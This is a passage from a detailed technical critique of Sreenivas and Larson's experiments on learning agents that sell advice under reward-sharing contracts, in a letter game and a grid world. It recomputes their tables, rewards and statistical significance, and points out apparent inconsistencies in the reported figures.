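The last row doesn't fit. This receiver loses 11.09 when it acts alone, so it should accept any share, and a sender taking a share of 0.8 would leave it only 9.7. But it kept 24.91, about half of what it earned with free advice. Sreenivas and Larson say that a stronger receiver tends to reject exploitative contracts, but rejecting a share of 0.8 would lower this receiver's reward by about 21 per episode. They report no acceptance rates for the grid, so it is unclear whether the receiver rejected high shares or the sender seldom proposed them.

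The receiver needs more honest advice to accept a proposal that gives the sender a larger share of the reward. For the simple receiver with good visibility and a sender at 90°, suppose that wholly self-interested advice would earn the receiver about −6. If the sender takes no share, p must be at least 0.3. If the sender takes a share of 0.6, the receiver has to earn 29.2 before the transfer to match its outside option, so p must be about 0.6.

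For both sides to want honest advice, the share must be above ĉ, the point at which honesty starts to benefit the sender, and no higher than the receiver's limit. The rough estimates of ĉ at 45° and 60° were about 0.7. The simple receiver with good visibility has a limit of 0.78, which leaves a narrow range of suitable shares, and the sender cannot propose any of them because it chooses shares in steps of 0.2. Yet Sreenivas and Larson report honest advice at 0.6 when interests are reasonably aligned, so either the estimates of ĉ are slightly too high or the sender did not always learn its best policy. If ĉ is about the same for the receiver with better search, that receiver's limit of 0.54 would rule out such a contract.

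Unlike p_min and ĉ, the highest acceptable share also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so it is affected by the unexplained gap of about 21 between the receiver's reward and its apple count. If the same gap exists when the simple receiver acts alone, it collects about 33 apples with good visibility, against 75 with honest advice. A contract that shared apples instead of reward would then have a limit of 0.56, and the sender could take only 0.4. Under the actual contract, the sender also absorbs its share of the gap, so the receiver can give up a larger fraction without being worse off.

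### Sharing losses

When the receiver's reward is negative even with advice, the receiver does better if the sender's share is higher. For example, the simple receiver gets −6.26 with poor visibility and free advice from a sender at 90°. If the rewards before the transfer stayed the same, a share of 0.8 would reduce this loss to 1.25, and the sender would bear the other 5.01.

This may explain one of Sreenivas and Larson's results better than their own explanation does. With poor visibility and opposed interests, the sender learned to charge nothing, which they attribute to the receiver learning that the advice had no value. But the simple receiver averaged −6.22 with free advice from this sender and −20.81 alone, so access to the advice raised its reward by about 15 per episode. The sender had a good reason to charge nothing in any case, because a share of a negative reward would have reduced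 its own reward.

Contract theory often rules out payments in one direction. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, for example, requires that agents never have to pay the principal, a rule known as limited liability. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) explains that such rules reflect the principal's "deeper pockets", which let it bear risk more easily. A large marketplace can usually bear a loss more easily than one of its sellers, so a contract that shares losses could appeal to the seller. But the marketplace writes the contract and would rather take a commission on sales, which are never negative.

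### How the receiver learns what to accept

The receiver in the grid doesn't know A or U₀, so it can't calculate a limit. For each of the 36 possible offers, it keeps one estimate of what it earns by accepting and another of what it earns by rejecting. It usually picks the option with the higher estimate, but explores with a probability of 5 per cent. After the episode, it moves the estimate for the option it chose a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. If an estimate starts at 0 and accepting always brings 10, the estimate reaches 1 after one acceptance, 6.5 after ten and 9 after 22.

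Rejecting has the same true value whatever the offer, but the receiver has to learn that value separately for each one. It has some time to do this because the sender starts with random offers and gradually makes fewer of them over the first 1,500 of 2,000 training episodes. This gives about 800 random offers, or 22 to 23 of each kind. *Fair Contracts* explains why a slow start is useful. In its model, the principal has to learn more slowly than the agents, because a principal who responded immediately to their current behaviour would offer them nothing before they had learned to refuse.

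The receiver can still make mistakes near its limit. With good visibility and simple search, accepting honest advice at a share of 0.8 earns it only about 1 less per episode than rejecting. If its reward varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, its estimate would keep fluctuating by about 1.1 even after long training. Accepting may also look worse early in training than it would later, because the receiver is still learning how to use the advice, and it gets no practice at this when it rejects.

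A receiver might also refuse a profitable contract to get a better one next time. Whether a program can learn this depends on what it remembers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) trained programs for both roles with ordinary reinforcement learning. The responder based its decision on the current offer alone and learned to accept any split.

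In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their programs a memory of both players' moves in the previous round. When the programs also learned slowly and gave much weight to future rewards, responders refused offers below 20 per cent of the total about four times in five. A refusal sometimes led the proposer to offer an equal split, so the responder could learn that refusing low offers led to better ones. Programs that forgot quickly or gave little weight to future rewards mostly settled on low offers.

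Sreenivas and Larson's receiver sees only the current offer, like the responder that accepted everything. Its discount factor of 0.9 might let it attach some value to the offers that follow a refusal, but their appendix describes a learner that treats each episode as a separate decision and so has no reason to hold out for a lower price.

### Why the recruiter accepted costlier contracts more often

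Over the course of 4,000 episodes of the letter game, the recruiter came to accept almost every contract. It also accepted contracts with larger shares more often than those with smaller shares. Sreenivas and Larson suggest that a share close to 1 attracts the recruiter because it transfers more of the risk to the professor, but they did not test this explanation.

Average rewards alone don't explain the recruiter's preference. If the professor follows his best policy, the recruiter averages 0 at any share, whether it accepts or rejects. But the professor often recommended only 45 per cent of the weak students instead of half. Following his letters then earns the recruiter about 1.7 per episode of 50 students before the transfer. It keeps all of that at a share of 0 but only 0.33 at a share of 0.8, so it should prefer the share of 0.

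A higher share makes the recruiter's reward less variable. When half of the weak students get letters, the standard deviation of its reward per episode falls from about 5.8 at a share of 0 to about 1.2 at a share of 0.8. A program that maximises its average reward is not designed to avoid variation, but the way it learns can make it do so. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a program that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. The program chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. After a run of losses, it mostly stops gambling, so it collects little evidence that could correct its low estimate of the gamble. Under the paper's conditions, the probability that it chooses the certain option approaches 1.

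This explanation may not apply to the recruiter, because its learning algorithm adds a bonus to the estimates of options it has rarely tried. Haupt and Narayanan prove that a large enough bonus removes the bias. But their proof is for a learner that weights all past results equally, whereas the recruiter discounts old results, so roughly the last 20 count most. The bias could more easily affect the receiver in the grid, which has no such bonus.

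Another explanation, which doesn't depend on variation, is that a contract reduces the recruiter's losses from mistakes. While the recruiter is learning, it sometimes hires students it should have turned down. If it has rejected the contract, it loses an average of 1/3 on each student it hires without a letter, and it bears the whole loss. Under a contract with a share of 0.8, it bears only a fifth of any loss. A recruiter that still makes mistakes can therefore earn more on average by accepting a contract with a large share than by rejecting it or accepting one with a small share.

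The timing of the professor's offers could also explain the pattern. The reported acceptance rates are averages over all of training, and they were especially high for the contracts that the professor came to offer most. If he offered costlier contracts more often towards the end, when the recruiter was accepting nearly everything, those contracts would have higher average rates even if the recruiter ignored the price.

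An experiment could separate these explanations by having the professor offer every share equally often throughout training. If the recruiter still preferred costlier contracts, a second experiment could let him share gains but not losses. If the preference then disappeared, that would suggest loss-sharing had caused it.

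## What do a learning sender and receiver settle on?

The formulas for p_min, ĉ and the highest acceptable share assume that both parties know what every offer is worth. The programs in Sreenivas and Larson's two experiments have to learn this by trial and error, and they don't always settle on the outcomes the formulas predict.

### The letter game

Both programs in the letter game are bandit learners, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". They face the same kind of problem as a gambler choosing among several machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. He learns only about the machine he plays, so he has to divide his plays between the machine that looks best and those he hasn't tried often enough to judge.

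The professor's arms are his possible signalling policies. Each is a pair ⟨p₁, p₂⟩, where p₁ is the probability that a strong student gets a letter and p₂ the probability that a weak one does. He can set p₁ to 0, 0.5 or 1 and p₂ to any multiple of 0.05, so he has 63 policies. The recruiter has two arms, hiring and not hiring. She learns the value of each arm separately for every combination of announced policy and letter, which makes her a contextual bandit learner.

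Both programs use discounted UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the arm whose average reward plus bonus is highest. As in the recruiter's decisions on contracts, rarely tried arms get a larger bonus and old rewards count for less. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, show why this helps when payouts change abruptly: a learner that weights all past rewards equally is slow to switch when another arm becomes the best. The professor has a similar problem, because the value of a policy changes as the recruiter learns how to respond to it. But with a discount factor of 0.95, his memory of about 20 plays is too short to cover 63 policies, so he has to keep retrying policies whose earlier rewards have lost much of their weight.

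Each trial covered 200,000 students in episodes of 50, and Sreenivas and Larson averaged their results over 100 trials.

The professor soon settled on two policies, ⟨1.0, 0.45⟩ and ⟨0.0, 0.55⟩. The first is close to the theoretical best, ⟨1.0, 0.5⟩. The second looks perverse, since no strong student ever gets a letter. But it sorts 300 students into the same two groups:

| Policy | Students with a letter | Students without a letter |
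|---|---|---|
| ⟨1.0, 0.45⟩ | 100 strong, 90 weak | 110 weak |
| ⟨0.0, 0.55⟩ | 110 weak | 100 strong, 90 weak |

Under the second policy, the recruiter learns to hire the students without letters. Nobody tells either program what a letter means, so either label can serve as a recommendation. The same thing happened in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where the professor signalled a strong student with a 1 in some runs and a 0 in others, and the recruiter read the signal correctly in both.

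The recruiter would be indifferent at p₂ = 0.5. At 0.45, the next value down, she gains only 10 on 190 hires, or about 0.05 per hire, while each hire brings her +1 or −1. She would need well over a thousand hires to be reasonably sure that her average gain was above zero. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who has to infer the sender's policy from past cases, and derives an upper limit on what the sender loses through the receiver's mistakes. This limit rises as the receiver gets closer to indifference. In the letter game, it falls to 0.05 per student after 1,600 students if the professor recommends a quarter of the weak ones, but only after about 91,000 if he recommends 45 per cent. These are worst cases. Still, the professor averaged 0.54 per student, compared with the 0.63 that ⟨1.0, 0.45⟩ would bring if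 he always used it and the recruiter always responded correctly, so his experiments and her mistakes noticeably lowered his average.

In an appendix, Sreenivas and Larson repeat the experiment with p₂ in steps of 0.02. They report that the professor mostly chose a p₂ of 0.38 to 0.48 when p₁ was 0, and 0.52 to 0.62 when p₁ was 1, and call this consistent with theory. As written, these ranges conflict with the obedience condition. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.52, letters go to 100 strong students and 104 weak ones, so a recruiter who hires them loses. With p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0.48, the group without letters has the same composition. If the two ranges are swapped, every policy in them satisfies the condition, so the description probably has them reversed.

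When the professor could also ask for a share of the recruiter's reward, in steps of 0.2, he converged on the same signalling policies but on no particular price. The price made little difference to him. At ⟨1.0, 0.45⟩, a share of 0.8 adds about 1.3 per episode to the 32 he gets from hires, and the number of hires itself varies by 3 or 4 from one episode to the next. (Sreenivas and Larson count 108 possible offers, but the steps they describe give 378. The figure of 108 would be right if p₂ also moved in steps of 0.2, but then the professor couldn't have chosen 0.45.)

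### The grid

The grid has 100 cells and holds one apple and one diamond at a time. When the receiver collects either, a new one appears elsewhere. At low visibility the receiver sees every cell within one step, diagonals included, and at high visibility every cell within five. Across all positions, the receiver sees an average of 8 cells at low visibility and 64 at high visibility (Sreenivas and Larson estimate roughly 10 and 50 per cent of the grid). They tested misalignment angles of 0°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 90° and 180° at both levels. Each combination had ten trials, with 2,000 training episodes followed by 100 test episodes.

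The sender is again a bandit learner, choosing among six values of p when advice is free and 36 offers when it can charge. It uses a simpler rule called ε-greedy, which usually repeats the offer with the best recent record and sometimes picks one at random. The receiver has two learners. The first uses Q-learning to accept or reject offers based on its table of estimates. The second uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to decide at every step whether to take the advised move. PPO raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. When the receiver declines the advice, it uses its fixed search method, so it learns when to rely on the advice but never gets better at searching by itself.

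The simple receiver's results fit a rule the paper doesn't state, in which an episode lasts 500 moves and both sides lose 0.05 on every move that collects nothing. This accounts for the gap of about 21 between each side's reward and the value of the objects collected. The better-searching receiver's results fit if its reward is a further 1.1 lower. The rule also gives a better estimate of how many apples the simple receiver finds without advice, about 4 at low visibility and 35 at high.

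If the receiver can move up, down, left and right, two random cells on the grid are on average 6.7 moves apart, so a receiver that always took the shortest route to the apple would collect about 75 apples in 500 moves. With free advice from a fully aligned sender, the actual receiver collected 74.8 at low visibility and 74.7 at high, so it must have learned to follow nearly all of the advice. The table gives the average numbers of apples and diamonds, in that order, at every angle.

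| θ | Low visibility, free | Low visibility, contract | High visibility, free | High visibility, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 75 / 4 | 64 / 3 | 75 / 4 | 72 / 3 |
| 30° | 66 / 28 | 65 / 15 | 70 / 7 | 68 / 6 |
| 45° | 53 / 45 | 59 / 23 | 68 / 8 | 68 / 6 |
| 60° | 31 / 62 | 46 / 31 | 65 / 8 | 64 / 6 |
| 90° | 15 / 69 | 25 / 49 | 57 / 18 | 63 / 7 |
| 180° | 15 / 68 | 13 / 63 | 53 / 16 | 55 / 7 |

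### Free advice in the grid

At low visibility, the sender usually chose p = 0, in line with the formula for p_min. As the sender's interests shifted towards diamonds, the receiver changed route, and the number of diamonds collected per episode rose from 4 to nearly 70.

At high visibility, the sender learned to use higher values of p, and lower ones as the angle increased towards 90°. The formula doesn't predict this. With purely self-serving advice from a sender at 45°, a receiver that couldn't see far earned about 33 per episode. The high-visibility receiver earns only 11.69 on its own, so p_min is still 0 at 45°, and it is about 0.02 at 60°. The learned values are probably higher because a receiver with 64 cells in view can take the apples it sees and consult the sender only when it sees none. To get its advice followed the rest of the time, the sender has to make it more useful.

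The results at 180° need another explanation. That sender loses 1 for every apple and gets nothing for a diamond, yet at low visibility the receiver collected as many diamonds as it did with a sender at 90°. If the sender also loses 0.05 on every empty move, a move that collects a diamond is worth 0.05 more to it than an empty one, and its best policy is to collect diamonds and avoid apples.

Even the opposed sender's advice increased the number of apples the simple receiver found, from 4 to 15 at low visibility and from 35 to 53 at high visibility. A receiver on its way to a diamond crosses the grid and comes across apples, while one that moves at random stays near where it started. The receiver with better search explores systematically when it sees no apple. By the same calculation, it finds about 14 apples alone at low visibility and 46 at high, and it found 14 and 47 with the opposed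 sender's free advice. So the simple receiver probably benefited from the opposed sender's advice only because its own search was so poor.

### Advice at a price

When interests were reasonably well aligned, the sender offered useful advice in return for a share of 0.8 or more at low visibility, and promised p = 1 in return for a share of 0.6 at high visibility. The opposed sender that asked for no share at low visibility also chose p = 0. Sreenivas and Larson place this switch above 90°, but the only angle they tested above 90° is 180°, so the experiment doesn't show where between the two it occurs.

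Behaviour changed most at low visibility. At 60°, contracts raised the number of apples from 31 to 46 and halved the number of diamonds. The difference in apples is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance over ten trials. At 180°, the counts hardly changed. Contracts had less effect with better search, where apples rose from 34 to 42 and diamonds fell from 54 to 46 at 60° and low visibility.

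However, the advice wasn't fully honest. If it had been, and the receiver had followed it, the counts at 30°, 45° and 60° would all have been close to 75 apples and 4 diamonds. At each of these angles, the number of diamonds fell only slightly more than halfway to 4. The number of apples moved a smaller fraction of the way to 75, perhaps because the receiver sometimes rejected the offer or ignored the advice and then found few objects of either kind.

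The sender may have stayed half-honest because it had little to gain from becoming more honest. The estimates of ĉ at these angles were between about 0.4 and 0.7, so at a share of 0.8 honest advice should be its best choice. But the rewards from the free-advice case imply that honest advice would bring it only 1 to 5 more per episode than self-serving advice, out of a total of 58 to 89. The sender's discount factor of 0.9 limits its evidence to the equivalent of ten plays, so random variation could easily hide such a small difference. Programs trained in the same way also ended up behaving quite differently under contracts. At 60°, the standard deviation of the apple count across trials was 12 with contracts, compared with 0.7 with free advice.

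Contracts also hurt the receiver somewhat when the two sides had no conflict. At 0° and low visibility, both sides want only apples and all advice is honest, but the receiver collected 64 apples instead of 75. Rejecting 15 per cent of the offers would produce that drop if the receiver finds 4 apples when it acts alone. A share of 1, which leaves the receiver no reason to follow good advice, could also have contributed.

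At high visibility, the counts changed little below 90° because the receiver was already collecting mostly apples. The clearest change came at 90°, where apples rose from 57 to 63 and diamonds fell from 18 to 7. At that angle, the sender gains from apples only through its share of the reward. A receiver with a good outside option agrees to a large share only in return for fairly honest advice, so the sender had to give up most of its diamonds to get any share at all.

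### A sender that knows everything

Sreenivas and Larson's sender already knows the receiver's rewards and both best policies, so it has to learn only how the receiver responds to a few offers. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) call such assumptions unrealistic. They study a sender that cannot offer payments, knows neither the receiver's rewards nor how often each situation occurs, and sees only what the receiver does. It first tries many policies to find where the receiver switches actions, then uses the best policy it can construct. Its total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over a million rounds it loses about 1,000 rounds' worth of reward, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

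The task is harder if the receiver has information that the sender cannot see, such as what a seller learns from her customers. For a receiver with two possible actions, *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives a method whose shortfall over a million rounds is about 32,000, again ignoring constants. A large marketplace might have enough rounds for either method. But both shortfalls also depend on the number of possible situations, and the receiver, apple and diamond can be arranged on the grid in almost a million ways. A sender that had to learn all this would be unlikely to do so in 2,000 episodes.

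### A sender that keeps its word

The announced p is always true in these experiments, but the receiver doesn't treat it as a promise. The program that accepts or rejects offers uses ⟨1, 0.6⟩ only as the name of a row in a table, and learns the row's value from experience. If the sender always gave self-serving advice under that name, the receiver would learn the value of that advice, just as the recruiter learned to hire students without letters. To learn this, the receiver needs the same announcement to go with the same behaviour each time.

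Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove a related result for persuasion without commitment, which they consider more realistic. Their receiver learns from experience how to respond to each signal. If its learning rule keeps its average regret low, the sender can use one suitable policy throughout and get nearly as much as it would with commitment.

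The announcement does help with learning, because it lets the recruiter keep a separate record for each policy. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the recruiter had no such announcement. The professor's early letters were close to random, so she learned to ignore them, and he then had no reason to make them informative. With a standard policy-gradient method (the family to which PPO belongs), they reached the worst outcome for both, with no one hired. They reached the persuasion outcome only when the professor's training included the obedience condition as a constraint. Sreenivas and Larson's professor also tries uninformative policies early on, but the recruiter records the results of each policy separately, so the early results don't count against the better policies he tries later.

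Advice can stay useful without any promise if the receiver adjusts quickly enough. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that uses Q-learning to choose its messages one by one. The adviser observes a number between 0 and 1 that the receiver wants to match, but it may want her to choose something higher. When their interests are the same, stable outcomes give at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full honesty in the main version of the model. When the adviser wants higher choices, the paper proves that no stable outcome exists. In simulations, the adviser gives all high numbers the same message and reports lower ones almost exactly, but it keeps exaggerating them and the receiver keeps adjusting. Both sides still do better than in the best equilibrium of the standard cheap-talk model. However, this receiver always knows the adviser's current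 policy and responds ideally, which the recruiter cannot do.

*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) cites models of an intermediate case, in which the sender's commitment binds only with some probability. Sreenivas and Larson's design could cover this case by letting the sender depart from the announced p in a fraction of episodes.

### A receiver that always pays

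Sreenivas and Larson's program enforces the contract by calculating the transfer from the receiver's true reward, which both sides can see. That reward appears to include a penalty for empty moves, so the sender shares that penalty as well as the value of the receiver's apples. A marketplace could measure a seller's sales on its own site, but it would have to rely on her reports of her costs and her sales elsewhere. At a share of 0.6, a seller who overstated her costs by $100 would pay $60 less. The sender in the experiments never has to account for misreporting when it sets a price.

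## Who gains: the sender, the receiver or both together?

In Sreenivas and Larson's grid, letting the sender charge for advice usually raised the sender's reward and lowered the receiver's. The combined reward fell at every angle. The paper gives each side's reward but not the sum. The table gives all three for the simple receiver, averaged over ten trials, with the standard deviation between trials in brackets.

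| θ, visibility | Receiver, free advice | Receiver, contract | Sender, free advice | Sender, contract | Total, free advice | Total, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, low | 53.7 (0.5) | 6.3 (3.7) | 53.7 (0.5) | 78.5 (22.9) | 107.4 | 84.8 |
| 30°, low | 45.2 (0.7) | 3.4 (4.9) | 50.3 (0.9) | 83.1 (8.4) | 95.6 | 86.5 |
| 45°, low | 33.2 (0.5) | 5.5 (3.6) | 49.5 (0.5) | 69.3 (6.9) | 82.8 | 74.8 |
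| 60°, low | 11.0 (0.7) | 3.8 (3.7) | 49.4 (0.8) | 50.5 (6.5) | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| 90°, low | −6.3 (1.3) | −3.4 (3.2) | 47.7 (2.5) | 34.8 (8.9) | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| 180°, low | −6.2 (1.1) | −8.4 (0.9) | −35.4 (1.1) | −33.9 (0.8) | −41.6 | −42.3 |
| 0°, high | 53.7 (0.5) | 20.1 (5.0) | 53.7 (0.5) | 81.0 (4.8) | 107.3 | 101.1 |
| 30°, high | 48.6 (2.3) | 17.5 (3.9) | 43.1 (1.5) | 70.5 (6.0) | 91.7 | 88.0 |
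| 45°, high | 46.6 (3.4) | 20.8 (4.0) | 32.2 (1.6) | 56.7 (6.4) | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| 60°, high | 43.3 (4.4) | 23.6 (4.2) | 18.2 (1.5) | 34.0 (11.4) | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| 90°, high | 35.3 (2.5) | 20.2 (4.3) | −3.4 (1.6) | 6.5 (7.3) | 31.9 | 26.6 |
| 180°, high | 31.8 (3.5) | 11.3 (0.9) | −74.8 (3.0) | −55.0 (1.1) | −43.0 | −43.8 |

The sender's average reward rose in 11 of the 12 conditions, the receiver's fell in 11, and their combined reward fell in all 12. At 0° and low visibility, for example, the sender's reward rose from 53.72 to 78.49 and the receiver's fell from 53.72 to 6.31, so the total fell from 107.44 to 84.80.

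If every empty move reduces each side's reward by 0.05, as the figures imply, the object counts show that the receiver at 0° and low visibility earned 42.4 per episode under contracts and gave 36.1 of that to the sender. But the receiver also collected fewer apples, and this sender is rewarded for apples too. The sender's reward before the transfer therefore fell by 11.3, and its net gain was 24.8. By the same calculation, the receiver gave the sender 85 to 92 per cent of its reward at low visibility and angles up to 60°, and 44 to 66 per cent at high visibility.

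At high visibility, even the opposed sender gained almost 20, although the receiver found only about two more apples per episode than with free advice. The receiver kept 11.26 of a reward of about 33. When interests are opposed, an apple adds nothing to the two sides' combined reward, which depends only on the number of empty moves. That combined reward barely changed, so the contract mostly moved reward from the receiver to the sender.

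At 90° and low visibility, the sender averaged 34.78 when it could take a share of the receiver's reward, compared with 47.67 when its advice was free. The receiver collected fewer diamonds, which lowered the sender's own reward by about 20, and the sender's share added only about 7. The sender could still have given self-serving advice without taking a share, so having the option should not have hurt a sender that knew how the receiver would respond. One or both programs therefore probably failed to learn their best choice.

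### Which differences are too small to read

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the standard deviation shows how much one trained program differs from another, while a confidence interval shows how precisely the trials have measured the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials. With ten trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average. For the sender at 0° and low visibility, the interval under contracts runs from 62 to 95. The whole interval lies above the 53.72 the sender earned from free advice, but a single new trial could easily fall outside the interval.

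Most of the changes in the sender's and receiver's rewards are much larger than this kind of noise. The sender's gain of 1.1 at 60° and low visibility could be noise, since its standard error is about 2. The receiver's gain of 2.8 at 90° and low visibility is 2.6 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing on its own, but one result that large could well arise by chance among 12 comparisons.

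The totals are harder to judge, because the standard deviation of a sum depends on whether the two rewards tend to rise and fall together, which the paper doesn't report. This is not a problem at 0°, where both sides' rewards depend almost entirely on apples. There the total falls by 22.6 at low visibility, about three standard errors, and by 6.3 at high visibility, about eleven. At high visibility and angles of 30° to 60°, the falls of 1.3 to 3.9 are too small to interpret individually. The direction is still informative, because all 12 totals fall, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if contracts made no difference and each total were equally likely to rise or fall.

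The average of ten trials can also hide a single bad one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scores in this field are often skewed, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that the actual error rates of standard tests can differ from their stated rates when the data don't meet the tests' assumptions. Suppose that at 0° and low visibility, nine trials had the same total and the tenth was much worse. To match the reported average and spread, each of the nine would need a total of about 92, and the tenth about 17. Each of the nine would still be 15 below the free-advice total, so one bad trial cannot account for the whole loss.

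### The better-searching receiver

Sreenivas and Larson ran 20 trials with the better-searching receiver. The sender's average rose in 6 of the 12 conditions, and the total fell in 11. The sender clearly gained at 0° (by 11.4 with low visibility and 6.3 with high) and at 30° with low visibility (by 7.9). It clearly lost at 180° with low visibility (by 7.9) and at 90° with high visibility (by 4.9). The other seven changes in its average are small compared with the variation between trials.

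These totals are harder to trust than the simple receiver's because they don't match the objects collected. At 0° and low visibility, the receiver collected 70.81 apples with free advice and 72.35 with contracts. An apple is worth 1 to each side, so the total should have risen by about 3, but the reported total fell from 96.92 to 84.76. It seems that the receiver gave up about 25 per episode but the sender received only about 10.

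The paper doesn't explain this gap, and similar gaps appear in most of the other contract results for this receiver. Based on the objects collected, the total fell in 9 conditions instead of 11. If the missing reward belongs to the sender, the sender's average reward rose in 9 conditions instead of 6. With the simple receiver, the summed rewards match the object counts at every angle, so those results are the better guide to how a contract affects the total.

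### The letter game

Contracts had much less effect in the letter game. The professor's average reward went from 0.54 to 0.55 per student and the recruiter's from 0.06 to 0.02, so the total fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Hiring a strong student adds 2 to the total and hiring a weak one adds nothing, so the total depends only on how many strong students the recruiter hires. She hired about 90 per cent of the strong students without contracts and about 86 per cent with contracts. Rounding could account for up to 0.02 of the 0.03 difference in the total, so even this small loss is uncertain.

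### Better off than what?

Whether a contract helps the receiver depends on what the receiver would have without it. With high visibility and a sender at 45°, the simple receiver earns 11.69 alone, 20.78 when the sender can charge and 46.59 when advice is free. It therefore earns about 9 more with the contract than with no adviser, but about 26 less than with an adviser that cannot charge.

A receiver deciding whether to sign a contract should compare it with acting alone. By that measure, the simple receiver gained in 11 of the 12 conditions and did 0.4 worse in the other, at 180° and high visibility. The better-searching receiver gained in 10. The figures for acting alone are averages over 100 episodes, reported without standard deviations, so a difference of 1 or 2 means little.

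A regulator deciding whether platforms may charge for advice would want to know whether receivers do better with contracts or with free advice. Each kind of receiver did worse with contracts in 11 of its 12 conditions. The better-searching receiver gained a lot in its one exception, at 180° and low visibility, where it averaged 1.19 with contracts and −9.49 with free advice, and found 24 apples instead of 14. Rejecting every offer would have left it with −11.09, so the opposed sender must have sold it better advice than it gave for free, which left the sender worse off.

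The comparison with free advice assumes that the sender would go on advising if it couldn't charge. Sreenivas and Larson's sender has to advise, and doing so costs it nothing. A real platform that couldn't charge might spend less on its advice or stop giving it. How much the sender would lose by stopping depends on what it earns when the receiver acts alone, which Sreenivas and Larson don't report.

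At 0° the sender's reward is the same as the receiver's, so the total when the receiver acts alone can be calculated. It is −41.62 at low visibility and 23.38 at high visibility, compared with 84.80 and 101.08 under contracts. A contract can therefore lower the total relative to free advice and still be far better for the pair than no advice. At other angles, the sender's reward depends partly on how many diamonds the receiver picks up by accident. The total under contracts is probably still much higher at 30° to 60°, because a receiver acting alone finds so few apples.

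Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, also compare how well a receiver does with and without an adviser. In their model, a person guesses a string of bits (zeros and ones) and scores a point for each correct guess. An AI that knows the string wants her to guess 1 as often as possible, and it cannot charge for its advice. They prove that if the AI uses the signalling policy that is best for itself, her expected score is at most 1.5 times what she could get from her prior knowledge alone. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing. The letter game is essentially the single-bit case, and the recruiter likewise gains nothing from the policy that is best for the professor.

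Misaligned advice helped the receiver far more in the grid than in the professor's case. At low visibility, free advice from a 45° sender raised the simple receiver's reward from −20.81 to 33.24. Their goals partly overlapped, and the receiver was very bad at searching alone. The sender can therefore ask for a share of the reward in return for its advice, whereas the professor has almost nothing to offer.

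### Why the total fell

The transfer cancels out of the total, so the loss must come from a change in the advice or in the receiver's actions. The shift towards honest advice does not explain the loss. At 60° and low visibility, a receiver that followed fully honest advice would have produced a total of about 73, compared with 60 under free advice. Contracts moved the receiver in that direction, towards more apples and fewer diamonds, but the total fell to 54 because it collected 16 fewer objects per episode. A receiver that goes mainly for apples will collect somewhat fewer objects than one that picks up both, but the receiver also collected 11 fewer objects at 0°, where all the advice was honest with or without a contract.

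Rejected offers could account for this. At low visibility, a rejection rate of 15 per cent would explain both the missing apples and the whole fall in the total, since each rejection lowers the two sides' combined reward by about 149. At high visibility, each rejection lowers it by about 84, and a rate of 7 per cent would be enough. If the receiver still made 5 per cent of its choices at random during the test episodes, it would reject about 2.5 per cent of offers by chance, so the other rejections would have to come from mistakes in what it had learned.

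Those mistakes seem to have been of different kinds. At 0° and high visibility, every trial lost roughly three apples per episode. At low visibility, the standard deviation was 11 apples, so some trials must have gone much worse than others.

The programs may also have had too much to learn. When the sender can charge, it has six times as many offers to choose from, so its random choices test each one about a sixth as often. The letter game provides some evidence that having more options can reduce a sender's average. When Sreenivas and Larson gave the professor 153 signalling policies instead of 63, without contracts, his average fell from 0.54 to 0.45. However, that average includes his experiments during training. The grid results come from test episodes after training, when the extra offers would do harm mainly because both programs had learned poorer estimates.

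Losses in total reward can shrink with time. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a principal that first estimates which payments will change an agent's behaviour and then uses them to raise the total. Under conditions on how the agent learns and explores, the average shortfall per episode from the best possible total goes to zero as the number of episodes grows. Sreenivas and Larson's sender, by contrast, tries to raise only its own reward, so more training would not necessarily produce the highest total.

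Another possibility is that a high share leaves the receiver too little reward to learn from. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that rescaling rewards more than doubled PPO's average reward on three tasks with simulated walking and hopping bodies. The paper suggests that rescaling helps because rewards should be about as large as the program's initial guesses about future reward. If that is right, a high share could make the receiver's rewards small compared with those guesses.

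But *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* found that rescaling had a negligible effect on PPO, because PPO already updated its value estimates often enough. The software that Sreenivas and Larson used also offers some protection. PPO learns from advantages, which measure how much better each choice turned out than expected. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* normalises advantages by default, and Sreenivas and Larson mention no change to that setting. If every advantage in a batch shrinks to a fifth of its size, normalising restores the original scale, so a share of 0.8 should do little harm by shrinking rewards. At a share of 1, every reward is zero, so normalising cannot restore the scale.

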